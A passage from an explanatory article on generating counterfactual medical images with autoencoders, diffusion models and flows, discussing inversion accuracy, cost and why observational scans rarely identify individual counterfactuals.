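- Direct effect: g(pa′, z) − g(pa, z)
- Indirect effect: g(pa, z′) − g(pa, z)
- Total effect: g(pa′, z′) − g(pa, z)

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 170 with the original parents and code, 110 with only the parents changed, 140 with only the code changed, and 90 with both changed. The direct effect is −60, the indirect effect is −30 and the total effect is −80. The direct and indirect effects add up to −90 rather than −80 because the effect of changing the code depends on the parents.

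The indirect effect relies on an image that combines an effusion with the code the patient would have had without one. Changing the parents alone could not produce this image, which De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call a cross-world counterfactual. On the digits, direct-effect images kept the identity of the original, while indirect-effect images kept its attributes and changed its style. Total-effect images generally matched the requested attributes slightly better than direct-effect images but were more likely to lose the identity of the original.

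Epidemiologists usually study interpretable mediators, such as blood pressure. This mediator is an array of learned numbers, so researchers cannot interpret the indirect effect of an effusion as, for example, its effect through lung compression. To isolate that effect, they would have to include lung volume in the causal graph, as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. To train one, researchers mix each scan x₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions:

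xₜ = √αₜ × x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) × ε

As t rises from 0 to T, αₜ falls from near 1 to near 0, and the scan fades into noise. A network receives xₜ, t and the parents, and learns to estimate the noise mixed into the scan. Below, n denotes this estimate. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise at each step.

The original sampling method adds fresh randomness at every step, so a given starting noise can lead to many images. A variant called the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) leaves this randomness out. The same starting noise and parents then always give the same image, which makes it possible to search for the noise behind a particular scan. Each generation step first estimates the clean image and then mixes it with slightly less noise:

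x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) × n) / √αₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ × x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) × n

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) uses this process as the image mechanism. The basic version of the method works as follows.

1. Start from the real image and give the network the actual parents.
2. At each step, estimate the noise n and the clean image x̂₀, then mix the two in the proportions for the next, noisier level.
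3. Continue to level T. The result is the inferred noise u, an array the size of the image.
4. Change the parents, and generate an image from u by the ordinary DDIM steps.

The inversion is only approximate, and a one-pixel example can illustrate this. Suppose that √αₜ₋₁ = 0.8 and √(1 − αₜ₋₁) = 0.6, and that √αₜ = 0.6 and √(1 − αₜ) = 0.8 at the next level. The pixel's value is 0.62, and the network estimates its noise as 0.10. The clean value is then (0.62 − 0.6 × 0.10) / 0.8 = 0.70, and the pixel's value at the next level is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.50.

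When the step is reversed, the network receives this noisier image and may estimate the noise differently. If it estimates 0.10 again, the pixel returns to 0.62. If it estimates 0.13, the clean value becomes 0.66 and the pixel becomes 0.606. Real models take smaller steps, so estimates at neighbouring steps differ less, but the errors can build up over hundreds of steps.

For any one scan, the result of the inversion depends on the parents, as it should. In the ventricle example, a volume of 50 in a 70-year-old means that u is 4 if the patient has the disease and 12 if not. Rasal and colleagues therefore give the network the actual parents during inversion. Some earlier methods left them out and supplied only the new parents during generation. Without the actual parents, the inferred noise has to account for the entire effusion, because no other input does.

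Across patients, however, the noise should not indicate who has an effusion, just as u in the ventricle example averages zero among both the sick and the healthy. Diffusion models do not fully meet this condition. Xing and colleagues point out that the image becomes pure noise only after infinitely many steps, so some information about the scan remains in u. The network's errors leave more information there. If the network attributes only part of the white shadow to the effusion, the rest stays in the noise and can reappear in the counterfactual.

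The noise u also does not reliably preserve features such as a person's identity, because the network alters the image at every step and nothing holds those features constant. Rasal and colleagues therefore add a code z, which a separate encoder extracts from the image and which stays the same throughout, a method they call semantic abduction. The model first infers z from the image, then inverts the diffusion process with z and the old parents to find u. It generates the counterfactual from u, z and the new parents. They train the encoder and the diffusion network together, under the same kind of penalty as in a variational autoencoder.

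On Morpho-MNIST digits, the code improved reconstruction of unchanged images but made the model less responsive to changes. The average pixel error with nothing changed fell from 0.0056 to 0.0014, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of images showing the intended digit after a change fell from 96.3% to 83.0%. That share probably fell because the encoder receives the image without its parents, and only the penalty discourages it from storing the old digit in z.

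Guidance, which amplifies the influence of the new parents, recovered most of the loss. With mild guidance, 97.7% of the images made with the code showed the intended digit, compared with 99.5% of those made without it. The reconstruction error was 0.0094 with the code and 0.0202 without it.

Guidance also moves generation away from the inversion path, which is why both reconstruction errors rose. Rasal and colleagues address this with dynamic abduction, which treats an extra input at each step as part of the noise and adjusts it until the guided path stays close to the inversion path. In portraits this preserved backgrounds, hairstyles and facial structure better, but it requires a separate optimisation for every image.

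### Flow matching

Flow matching replaces the separate denoising steps with continuous motion. A network learns a velocity v, which gives the direction and speed at which an image should change at time t, so that random noise at t = 0 becomes a realistic scan at t = 1. To train it, researchers pair a noise image u with a real scan x and choose a point on the straight line between them:

xₜ = (1 − t) × u + t × x

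The velocity along this line is x − u, and the network learns to predict it from xₜ, t and the parents. Many such lines can pass through the same point, so the network learns the average of their velocities, and the paths it produces usually curve.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* gives the formulas for a counterfactual. Abduction follows the velocity back from the scan under the old parents, and prediction follows it forward from the noise under the new ones:

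u = x − ∫₀¹ v(xₜ, t, pa) dt

x′ = u + ∫₀¹ v(xₜ, t, pa′) dt

If the velocity varies smoothly enough, only one path passes through any point at a given time. Following the path backward from a scan then gives exactly one u, and following it forward under the same parents returns the scan. The model needs neither an encoder nor a separate term for pixel noise.

For a single pixel with a bell-shaped distribution, the flow gives the same result as the autoencoder. A brightness of 182 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of 170, so the flow maps it back to u = 1.5 and then forward to a brightness of 99. In a whole image the results can differ, because the flow transforms all the pixels together and fine detail can shift along with the anatomy.

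A computer has to follow the path in a finite number of steps, and too few steps make the inversion inaccurate. The same paper measured the average pixel error on 192 by 192 pixel chest X-rays, first with nothing changed and then after making a change and undoing it.

| Method | Nothing changed | Changed and undone |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, 50 steps | 2.70 | 20.62 |
| Flow, 250 steps | 0.55 | 1.23 |
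| Flow, step size adjusted automatically | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 3.10 | 2.90 |

With 50 steps, the flow was about seven times worse than the hierarchical autoencoder at undoing a change, but with 250 steps it was more than twice as good.

The paper shows that straighter paths need fewer steps, using an artificial problem in which the parent is an angle, the noise sets the dimensions of an ellipse, and the true counterfactual is another point on the same ellipse. With only two steps, an ordinary flow had an average error of 33.6%, while a flow trained to take straighter paths had an error of 1.1%. When the straighter flow had enough steps to be accurate, randomness in the abduction step raised its error from 0.8% to 3.1%.

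Xing and colleagues use flow matching in a compressed space instead of on the pixels. An encoder E shrinks the X-ray, the flow does its work on the compressed version, and a decoder D restores it to full size. If T stands for the flow from noise to compressed image, the counterfactual is

x′ = D(T(T⁻¹(E(x), pa), pa′)).

The flow T is invertible but the encoder is not, so any detail the encoder discards cannot be recovered. Two X-rays that differ only by a faint fracture line could have nearly the same compressed version, and the decoder would then return nearly the same image for both. In the 2020 autoencoder, the pixel noise would have carried the line into the counterfactual, but the latent flow has no pixel noise term. Xing and colleagues try to limit this loss of detail by training the encoder and decoder together with the flow.

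They also measured how much of the error came from the encoder by applying an encoder and decoder trained on the CheXpert X-rays to X-rays from another collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, without the flow. The restored images differed from the originals by 0.097 on LPIPS, a measure that compares the features an image-recognition network finds in two images and is 0 if they are identical. Adapting the encoder and decoder to the new collection cut the difference to 0.047. The flow's own error fell roughly tenfold when the number of steps rose from 200 to 1,000, but extra steps cannot restore detail the encoder has discarded.

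Xing and colleagues also tested whether the inferred noise still contained information about the parents. They trained simple classifiers to predict each parent from the noise and scored them by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Mechanism | View | Sex | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent flow | 0.967 | 0.761 | 0.571 |
| Image-space flow | 0.972 | 0.832 | 0.833 |

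In both cases, the view could be recovered from the noise almost perfectly. If a user asks for the other view, the generator therefore starts from noise that still contains information about the original view. The latent flow removed most of the information about effusion that a simple classifier could use. Xing and colleagues did not run this test on a diffusion model.

They discuss these results in connection with the Markovian assumption, but the test cannot detect an unrecorded common cause. A flow that fitted the data perfectly would turn every group's X-rays into noise with the same distribution, even if heart failure had caused both the effusion and an enlarged heart. Scores above 0.5 therefore point to imperfect fitting or inversion.

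### Exact inversion, resolution and cost

The model families differ in how well they recover the original scan and in how many times a network must run to make one counterfactual. The image sizes and step counts below come from experiments by De Sousa Ribeiro, Rasal, Xing and their colleagues, and from chest X-ray tests of image-space flows.

| Family | Recovery of the original scan | Image size in pixels | Work per counterfactual |
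|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Exact if z and e stay the same | 28 × 28 (digits) | One encoding, two decodings |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | Exact if all codes and e stay the same | 192 × 192 | One encoding, two decodings |
| Diffusion | Approximate | 64 × 64 (faces), 256 × 256 (compressed) | 1,000 steps each way in the compressed version |
| Image-space flow | Exact in theory, close with enough steps | 192 × 192 | About 250 steps each way |
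| Latent flow | Limited by the encoder | 256 × 256 | 200 steps each way, plus encoding and decoding |

Autoencoders are by far the quickest. According to their formula, they should also recover the original image perfectly, but the hierarchical model in the chest X-ray test had an average pixel error of 3.1 even when nothing was changed. Reusing both the codes and the pixel noise would have left only rounding error, so published scores depend on how researchers implement abduction as well as on the type of model.

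Image-space methods need a lot of computation at high resolution, because every step processes the whole image and doubling its width and height quadruples the number of pixels. Working in a compressed space reduces the computation per step, though the model can still be large. The flow of Xing and colleagues has 766 million parameters, and its encoder and decoder have another 84 million. The image-space flow in the 192-pixel test had 22 million parameters and fitted on a single graphics processor.

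Xing and colleagues compared four methods on the same X-rays at 256 by 256 pixels. When they changed nothing, the LPIPS difference from the original was 0.011 for an image-space flow, 0.017 for their latent flow, 0.032 for diffusion and 0.045 for a hierarchical autoencoder. When they changed the view and then changed it back, the image-space flow was still closest to the original, at 0.048, but the latent flow was furthest from it, at 0.116. However, the latent flow produced the most realistic images.

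This comparison is between particular systems more than between model families. The diffusion model also worked in a compressed space, so its score includes losses from an encoder. The hierarchical autoencoder had only 8.1 million parameters, and its prior depended on the parents. The gap between the two flows is easier to explain, since only the latent flow discards detail before it is applied. This favours the image-space flow for scans in which a small finding must be preserved through the change, provided that the flow takes enough steps.

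## Why observational scans do not determine the counterfactual

With enough steps, an image-space flow can recover the noise behind a scan almost exactly, but only the noise as defined by that model. A second model could fit the same scans equally well, infer different noise for the same patient and produce a different counterfactual. Observational scans could not show which of the two was right.

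A query is identifiable if this cannot happen. Write P(M) for the distribution of observed data under a structural causal model M, and Q(M) for the model's answer to a query, such as how a certain patient's scan would look without the disease. Q is identifiable within a class of models if, for any two models M₁ and M₂ in that class,

P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

The model class contains every model that meets the stated assumptions, such as a given causal graph and independent noise terms. Adding assumptions shrinks the class, which can make a query identifiable.

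*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* criticises earlier image methods, including those of Pawlowski, Rasal and their colleagues, for generating counterfactuals without showing that the counterfactuals are identifiable. Two of its three authors had worked on some of those methods.

### What ordinary scans can determine

Interventions are the easier case. Suppose that researchers have recorded all the parents of the scan, and that the noise u is independent of them. Then

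P(x | do(pa)) = P(x | pa).

The scan is x = f(pa, u) whether we set the parents or select patients who already have those parent values. Setting the parents does not affect u, and selecting patients does not change the distribution of u because u is independent of the parents. A conditional generator that fits the data therefore also produces correct samples under interventions, at least for combinations of parent values that occur in the data.

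Bareinboim and colleagues give the general rule for Markovian models. An intervention deletes from the joint distribution the factors for the variables it sets and keeps the rest. In the ventricle example, do(disease = 0) deletes the factor for disease and keeps the one for age. Anyone with enough records of age, disease and volume could therefore calculate the average volume under this intervention, 34 millilitres, without knowing the equation.

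Some averages over real patients are identifiable too. If u is independent of the parents, it has the same distribution among 70-year-olds with the disease as among those without it. If the sick 70-year-olds had been healthy, their volumes would therefore have had the same distribution as those of healthy 70-year-olds, with an average of 38 millilitres instead of 46. This makes the disease's average effect of 8 millilitres identifiable, but the data do not determine which healthy volume each sick patient would have had.

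### Two models that disagree about one patient

Let x be a single measurement and let u follow a standard bell curve. In model A, x = u both with and without the disease. In model B, x = u with the disease and x = −u without it. Because the bell curve is symmetric around zero, both models predict the same distribution of measurements in each group and the same results from any experiment. For a patient with the disease and x = 1.5, model A gives a healthy value of 1.5 and model B gives −1.5.

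The same change works in the ventricle example if u is symmetric around zero. For the 70-year-old patient, whose u is 4, the original equation gave a healthy volume of 38 + 4 = 42 millilitres. If the equation for healthy people is instead 10 + 0.4 × age − u, the patient's healthy volume is 38 − 4 = 34 millilitres. The patient's ventricles are larger than usual for someone with the disease, but under the second equation they would be smaller than usual without it.

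That seems biologically absurd and is easy to rule out by assumption. In *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) prove that the counterfactual of a single continuous number is identifiable if the number always rises with the noise, or always falls with it, whatever the values of its parents. They assume a known graph and no unobserved common causes.

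Abduction can recover the wrong noise and still give the right counterfactual. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* illustrates this with a parent that is 0 or 1 and noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. For an observed x of 0.8 with the parent at 0, the mechanism x = pa + u gives u = 0.8, while x = pa + 1 − u gives u = 0.2. Both predict that x would be 1.8 with the parent at 1. A third mechanism, x = u for parent 0 and x = 2 − u for parent 1, fits the same data but predicts 1.2. The second mechanism reverses the first one's noise labels for both values of the parent, while the third reverses them only for parent 1. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that, for invertible mechanisms, relabelling the noise leaves counterfactuals unchanged only if the relabelling is the same for all values of the parents.

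### Rotating the noise

An image contains many numbers, and two are enough to make the problem much harder. Suppose that x = (x₁, x₂) records how far a patient's heart width and lung height are from the average for people with the same parents, in standard deviations. Let u = (u₁, u₂) be two independent draws from a standard bell curve. Again there are two models:

- Model A: x = u with and without the disease.
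- Model B: x = u with the disease, and x = Ru without it, where R turns every point 90 degrees around the origin, so that R(u₁, u₂) = (−u₂, u₁).

The density of u depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. Both models therefore give the same cloud of points in each group, and the same cloud under each intervention. Suppose a patient with the disease is at (2, 0), with a very wide heart and lungs of average height. Without the disease, the patient would still be at (2, 0) according to model A, but would be at (0, 2) according to model B, with a heart of average width and very tall lungs.

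Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman turn this into a general impossibility result. They divide the possible values of the parents into two sets, keep the true mechanism f(pa, u) on the first, and replace it with f(pa, Ru) on the second, where R rotates the two-dimensional noise u. The new mechanism fits the data exactly as well as f, but gives different counterfactuals whenever the intervention moves a patient's parent values from one set to the other. The only exception is a mechanism whose output does not change when the noise rotates, and such a mechanism does not need two-dimensional noise. Choosing a different noise distribution does not help, because one can first transform the noise to be Gaussian and then rotate it.

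This result holds even with infinite data, a known graph and no unobserved common causes. It applies to the generators used for scans because variational autoencoders, diffusion models and flows usually start from this kind of noise. A rotation in two dimensions has one angle, but with one noise value per pixel of a 192 by 192 image, a rotation has about 680 million independent angles. Requiring similar parents to give similar images would not rule out rotations, because the angle could increase gradually with age.

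### Why exact inversion does not help

Both models in the rotation example are invertible, so each recovers its own noise exactly. Each returns (2, 0) when nothing changes and when someone removes the disease and then restores it. A test of how well a generator reproduces the original scan would therefore give both models a perfect score. *Causal-Adapter* acknowledges this limit in its own method, which recovers original images well but has no guarantee that its counterfactuals are identifiable.

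In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish abduction from inversion, two operations that are often given the same name. Abduction infers the noise of a stated causal model, so its result is only as trustworthy as that model's assumptions. Inversion searches numerically for an input from which a generator reproduces the image, with no guarantee that this input reflects the image's causes. In a brain scan, the noise has to account for the depth of the slice, the folds of the cortex and the scanner's intensity profile. One image method represents all this as a code plus pixel noise, another as a map of noise, and a third as a map, a code and guidance inputs. Vishnubhatla and colleagues conclude that the noise these methods recover is a property of the model rather than of the image.

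*The Causal Round Trip* (2025) makes a more optimistic case for identifiability in diffusion models, based on independent noise and an invertible mechanism. It adds that training tends to favour the simplest transformation that explains the data. Both models in the rotation example have independent noise and an invertible mechanism, so these conditions cannot show which is correct. The preference for simplicity may explain why a training method reaches similar answers each time, but the body need not follow the rule that is simplest for a network to learn.

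### The causal hierarchy theorem

The examples so far are typical. Causal questions fall into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. A higher level collapses to a lower one if every model that matches the true model on the lower level also matches it on the higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that, for almost every structural causal model, no level collapses. "Almost every" means that if the true model were drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of a collapse would be zero.

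Their simplest example of the gap between interventions and counterfactuals is a coin-flip version of model B. Half the patients, chosen at random, receive a treatment, and a second fair coin determines who recovers. In one model, patients recover on heads with or without treatment. In the other, treated patients recover on heads and untreated patients recover on tails. Under both models, half the patients in each group recover, so a randomised trial would show no effect. But the models differ on what would have happened to a patient who was treated and died, for whom the second coin must have shown tails. Without treatment, this patient would certainly have died under the first model and survived under the second.

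There are exceptions, but they are fragile. For example, if the outcome always equals the treatment, no noise is left to pair differently, so experiments determine every counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that causal inference is still possible despite the theorem. The theorem shows that data from a lower level must be combined with assumptions to answer questions at a higher level, as with the Markovian graph that made interventions identifiable above.

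### The image version

The theorem covers variables with finitely many values, and Pan and Bareinboim (2024) extend it to images in *Counterfactual Image Editing*. In their model, a few labelled features, such as age and hair colour, combine with noise to produce the image. They assume that a viewer can read these features off the image. They show that images and labels alone are almost never enough to compute a distribution over pairs of original and counterfactual images.

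Their main example uses portraits in which 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. Two models produce exactly the same portraits but disagree about how likely a young man without grey hair would be to have it if he were old. In the model treated as the truth, whether a person would be grey when young is independent of whether they would be grey when old, so the probability is 40%. In the rival model, hair colour depends on the hidden factors that determine age, not on age itself, so changing his age leaves his hair unchanged and the probability is 0%.

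A causal graph with an arrow from age to hair colour rules out the rival model but does not determine the counterfactual. Pan and Bareinboim give a third model that fits both the graph and the data. In this model, everyone who would be grey when young would also be grey when old, and ageing turns a quarter of the others grey, so the young man has a 25% chance of turning grey.

Of 100 young men, 20 have grey hair and 80 do not, and 40 of the 100 would have grey hair if they were old. If those 40 include all 20 men who are already grey, the other 20 come from the 80 who are not, so the probability that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old is 20/80 = 25%. If the 40 include none of the men who are already grey, the probability is 40/80 = 50%. The data and the graph allow any probability from 25% to 50%. Most people would choose 25% because ageing rarely reverses grey hair,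 but they couldn't learn that from the portraits.

Features without labels cause a second problem. Suppose that half of the people in the portraits smile, at every age. In one model, ageing does not change whether a person smiles. In another, ageing always turns a smile into a neutral face and a neutral face into a smile. Half the people smile at every age in both models, so both produce the same portraits. The direction of head tilt in brain scans could cause the same problem. Pan and Bareinboim prove that because of these two problems, the full image counterfactual is not identifiable even with a known graph.

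### Preserving only chosen features

Their response is to ask for less. The user chooses a set of labelled features to care about, and an estimator is acceptable if it meets two conditions:

1. It reproduces the observed distribution of images and labels.
2. For the chosen features, its counterfactual probabilities lie within the narrowest range that the data and the graph allow.

If the user cares only about sex and age, making the young man old must leave him male, because age does not affect sex in the graph. His hair and smile may change in any way. If the user also cares about hair colour, the man's hair must turn grey with a probability between 25% and 50%. An editor that changes only age never turns anyone's hair grey, so it fails this second condition. Pan and Bareinboim prove that any model that fits the data and respects the graph meets both conditions for any choice of labelled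 features.

One test used images of coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. Digit and colour were correlated, but neither caused the other, and both affected whether there was a bar. If a red 3 with a bar is changed into a 6, it should stay red, and the bar should disappear with a probability of at least 66%. The proposed model stayed within this range in all four runs, and none of the three methods it was compared with did. For example, a conditional autoencoder tended to change the colour, while another method kept both the colour and the bar.

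For medical scans, this guarantee is useful but narrow. It covers only chosen features that are labelled, take a limited number of values and are visible in the image. An estimator could handle effusion, sex and age group correctly and still change the patient's ribs. The guarantee can also allow a wide range of answers. For example, it allows a bar to disappear 66% of the time or always, and for a single image it often allows either result.

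### Training a second model to disagree

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a way to measure how much the non-identifiability matters in a particular case.

1. Train a generator in the usual way.
2. Train a second generator that must fit the data as well as the first, but whose counterfactuals differ from those of the first as much as possible.
3. Treat the remaining difference as an estimate of the first model's worst-case error.

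They first tried this on the rule linking thickness and brightness in Pawlowski and colleagues' digits, where brightness is a single number that rises with the noise. The second model's fit to the data began to worsen as soon as they rewarded disagreement, as expected when the counterfactual is identifiable.

They then built a case with two-dimensional noise and a two-dimensional outcome. The second model still fit well until the average squared difference between its counterfactuals and the first model's reached about 1. They had scaled the problem so that the true counterfactuals also differed from the original observations by about 1 on average. In the worst case, the learned counterfactuals were therefore about as inaccurate as leaving every observation unchanged.

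A large disagreement is strong evidence that the assumptions are too weak, but a small one is less conclusive because the second network may have missed a rival. The search would be much harder for scans than for these tests, which involved only one or two numbers per case.

### Which failures survive unlimited data

A generator can also give the wrong counterfactual because of an unobserved common cause or an incorrect causal graph. These failures differ from the non-unique noise in the rotation example and need different remedies.

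Bareinboim and colleagues give an abstract example of an unobserved common cause, which can be read as a story about a drug. Doctors give the drug to exactly those patients who have a hidden trait, half of the population, and a quarter of the treated patients recover. In one model, the recovery rate would still be a quarter if everyone took the drug. In another, every patient without the trait would recover on the drug, so the overall rate would be 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. No one without the trait has taken the drug, so more records of the same kind could not distinguish the two models. A similar problem arises in chest X-rays when unrecorded heart failure causes both an effusion and an enlarged heart. Even the estimated average effect of removing the effusion may then be wrong.

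A wrong graph can also go undetected however much data is collected. Suppose that three yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each copies its cause nine times out of ten. The data look the same whether the arrows run from the first variable to the last or the other way. But setting the first variable to "yes" gives the last an 82% chance of being "yes" if the arrows run from first to last, and a 50% chance if they are reversed. More data can expose some wrong graphs, such as one that leaves two clearly associated variables unconnected, but not a reversed chain like this one. Solving the noise problem would not remove the need for the right graph. *CAFE* (2026), a method for predicting counterfactuals, shows that under suitable conditions each candidate graph gives exactly one answer for an individual, but different graphs can give different answers.

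| Source of failure | With unlimited ordinary scans | With unlimited randomised experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved common cause | Remains | Average effects become correct |
| Wrong graph | Remains, unless the graph contradicts associations in the data | Experiments on the variables concerned can expose it |
| Non-unique noise | Remains | Remains |

A fourth kind of error comes from imperfect training, and unlimited data would reduce it. For example, Xing and colleagues found traces of effusion in their models' noise.

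Researchers cannot assign disease or age at random, but they can randomly assign patients to scanners. Scanning the same patients on two machines would be more informative, because each pair of scans shows approximately which image from one machine corresponds to which image from the other. In the rotation example, a single accurate pair would distinguish model A from model B. A patient cannot be scanned both with and without a disease on the same day, so for disease, the choice between the models depends on assumptions about how the disease changes the body.

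## Assumptions under which the counterfactual is determined

To determine the counterfactual for a single measurement, it is enough to assume that in the body the measurement always rises with the noise, whatever the values of its parents. Each patient then keeps the same rank when the parents change. For example, someone whose ventricles are larger than those of 79% of 70-year-olds with the disease would, without the disease, have larger ventricles than 79% of healthy 70-year-olds.

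Write F(x | pa) for the share of people with parents pa whose measurement is at most x. The counterfactual is then

x′ = F⁻¹(F(x | pa) | pa′),

where F⁻¹ turns a share back into a measurement. Researchers need only the two distributions, which ordinary data provide, and not the equation behind them. Suppose that ventricular volumes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 millilitres in both groups. The patient's 50 millilitres is 0.8 standard deviations above the sick average of 46, at the 79th percentile. The 79th percentile among the healthy is 38 + 0.8 × 5 = 42, the same answer as before. If healthy volumes had a standard deviation of only 2.5, the answer would be 40.

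Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove the result by comparing two increasing mechanisms that fit the same data. They rescale the noise in each to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which turns it into the patient's percentile. Any function linking the two sets of percentiles must be increasing and keep the values evenly spread. Only the identity function does both, so each patient has the same percentile under both mechanisms.

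Images have thousands of pixel values and no natural order from lowest to highest. Researchers have tried to address this by using extra information in the data or by extending the idea of an increasing function to many dimensions.

### Using a recorded common cause

A common cause of the parents and the noise can help determine the counterfactual if it is recorded, although such causes are normally a problem. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) assumes a recorded variable z that meets the backdoor criterion, which here means that the noise is independent of the parents among patients with the same z. It also assumes that the mechanism is invertible, but not that it is monotonic in any variable.

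An invented example shows why this can rule out the rotated model from the previous section. Patients attend one of three clinics, which differ in how common the disease is and in their patients' build. The noise u = (u₁, u₂), which sets heart width and lung height, forms a round cloud centred on (0, 0) at the first clinic, (1, 0) at the second and (0, 1) at the third. Models A and B both centre the noise of the second clinic's sick patients on (1, 0). Model A centres the noise of that clinic's healthy patients there too, but model B rotates it by 90 degrees, which centres it on (0, 1). Researchers can use the clinic's records to tell which model is right.

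For noise with d dimensions, the theorem requires d + 1 values of z at which the vectors

(p(u | z), ∇p(u | z))

are linearly independent, for every u. Here p(u | z) is the density of the noise given z, and ∇p is its gradient. In the clinic example, this means that the three centres must not lie on one line. The proof differentiates with respect to the parents, so it covers continuous parents such as age. A yes-or-no parent such as disease needs a slightly stronger condition, which the three clinics happen to meet.

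For a chest X-ray of 192 by 192 pixels, the theorem would require 36,865 suitable values of z. A continuous variable such as age has enough values, but it would also have to alter the noise in each of 36,864 independent directions, which no recorded variable is likely to do. Rotations remain possible in any part of the noise that z does not influence, such as the detector noise. The mechanism must also be the same for every z, so the theorem would not apply if the clinics used different scanners and the scanner was not included among the parents.

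The method works well in two dimensions. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues devised the ellipse problem on which the flow-matching paper later tested straighter paths. In their version, a recorded variable influences both the parent (the angle) and the noise (the ellipse's dimensions). Their network generated noise from this variable, then passed the noise and the angle through a single invertible flow that had to fit the data at every value of the variable. Its average error was 1%. An ordinary conditional generator had an error of 6,607%, or 6,582% when it also received the recorded variable as an input.

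### Optimal transport

If the noise is already independent of the parents, no such variable is available. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to extend the increasing-function condition to several dimensions in this case. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* proposes an extension based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

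For each value of the parents, the mechanism T(u; pa) must turn the noise distribution into the distribution of scans with those parents. Many functions do this. The paper chooses the one with the smallest average squared distance between u and T(u; pa). A theorem that Yann Brenier published in 1991 guarantees that there is exactly one such function if the noise has a density and both distributions have finite variance. It also gives the function's form:

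T(u; pa) = ∇φ(u; pa),

where φ is convex in u, meaning that it curves upwards or is flat in every direction. The gradient of a convex function is monotone in the following sense. For any two noise values u and v,

(T(u; pa) − T(v; pa)) · (u − v) ≥ 0,

where the dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. In one dimension, this condition simply means that T never decreases as u increases. In several dimensions, it means that the difference between two scans never points against the difference between their noises.

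This rules out model B in the rotation example and leaves only model A. A 90-degree rotation of the noise is not the gradient of any function, and it moves points that the optimal map would leave in place.

The strictest version of the theorem also assumes that the set of possible scans is convex and that their density is bounded above and below. In a convex set, the average of any two possible scans is also a possible scan. Chest X-rays do not meet this condition, since averaging two with ribs at different heights produces an image with two sets of ribs. The paper calls its conditions standard and often stronger than necessary, and suggests adding slight noise to the images so that they have a density. Brenier's uniqueness result does not require convexity, but without convexity the optimal map may have jumps, where nearly identical noise values produce quite different scans.

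### Why each batch must share its parents

Nobody can compute the optimal map for X-rays exactly, so the paper approximates it during flow matching. Ordinary flow matching pairs noise with scans at random. A common refinement draws a batch of each and pairs them to minimize the total squared distance. This straightens the paths and, with very large batches, approaches the optimal map.

The refinement goes wrong if a batch mixes patients with different parents. Suppose the batch contains the noise values −1 and 1, a healthy patient with a ventricular volume of 38 and a sick patient with a volume of 46. The optimal pairing gives −1 to the healthy patient and 1 to the sick one. Over many batches, healthy patients receive mostly low noise and sick patients mostly high noise, so the noise is no longer independent of disease. When a user removes a patient's disease, the network receives a noise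 value that was rarely paired with healthy patients during training.

The paper's remedy is to fill each batch with patients who have the same values of the parent variables. For X-rays, the paper matches patients exactly on sex, race and disease, and sorts age into narrow bins. Changing the bin width from two to five made little difference.

### A monotone mechanism does not always preserve order

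The paper's main theorem makes a claim about the counterfactual map, which goes directly from the original scan to the new one:

T*(x) = T(T⁻¹(x; pa); pa′).

According to the theorem, this map is also strictly monotone, so an intervention preserves the order of patients. But T* is a composition of two monotone maps, and in several dimensions such a composition need not be monotone.

Here is a counterexample with two measurements, heart width x₁ and lung height x₂. Let the inverse of the old mechanism be

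u₁ = x₁ + 0.9x₂ and u₂ = 0.9x₁ + x₂,

and let the new mechanism be

x₁′ = u₁ and x₂′ = 10u₂.

The old and new mechanisms are each the gradient of a convex function, but the map from factual to counterfactual measurements may not be monotone. For example, if one patient's measurements differ from another's by (3, −1), the first patient has a wider heart and shorter lungs. The inverse of the old mechanism turns this difference into (2.1, 1.7), and the new mechanism turns that into (2.1, 17), so the first patient has much taller lungs than the second in the counterfactual. The inner product of the old and new differences is 3 × 2.1 − 1 × 17 = −10.7, and a monotone map would never give a negative value.

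The example also meets the theorem's other conditions. If the noise is uniform on a square, as the theorem assumes, the measurements are uniform on a parallelogram before the change and on a rectangle after it. The differences above are too large for a square with sides of length 1, but scaling them down by the same factor does not change the sign.

The proof in the paper's appendix gets a positive number by using a different product, which weights the differences by the derivative of the inverse mechanism. In the example, this replaces (3, −1) with (2.1, 1.7), and the result is 2.1 × 2.1 + 1.7 × 17 = 33.3. The weighted result is correct, but the theorem is written with the ordinary product. According to a remark in the same appendix, the ordinary version holds if the derivatives of the two maps give the same result in either order, but the theorem's assumptions don't ensure this.

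De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, reach the same conclusion from the mathematics of transport. They show that composing two optimal maps does not generally give an optimal map. One exception they identify is when every measurement is independent of the others in every group, so each can be matched by its own rank.

### The answer depends on the noise distribution

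Nobody knows the true distribution of the noise behind a scan, so researchers choose one, called the prior. The choice affects the counterfactual when the noise has several dimensions, but not when it has only one, because the patient's percentile is then the same under any continuous prior.

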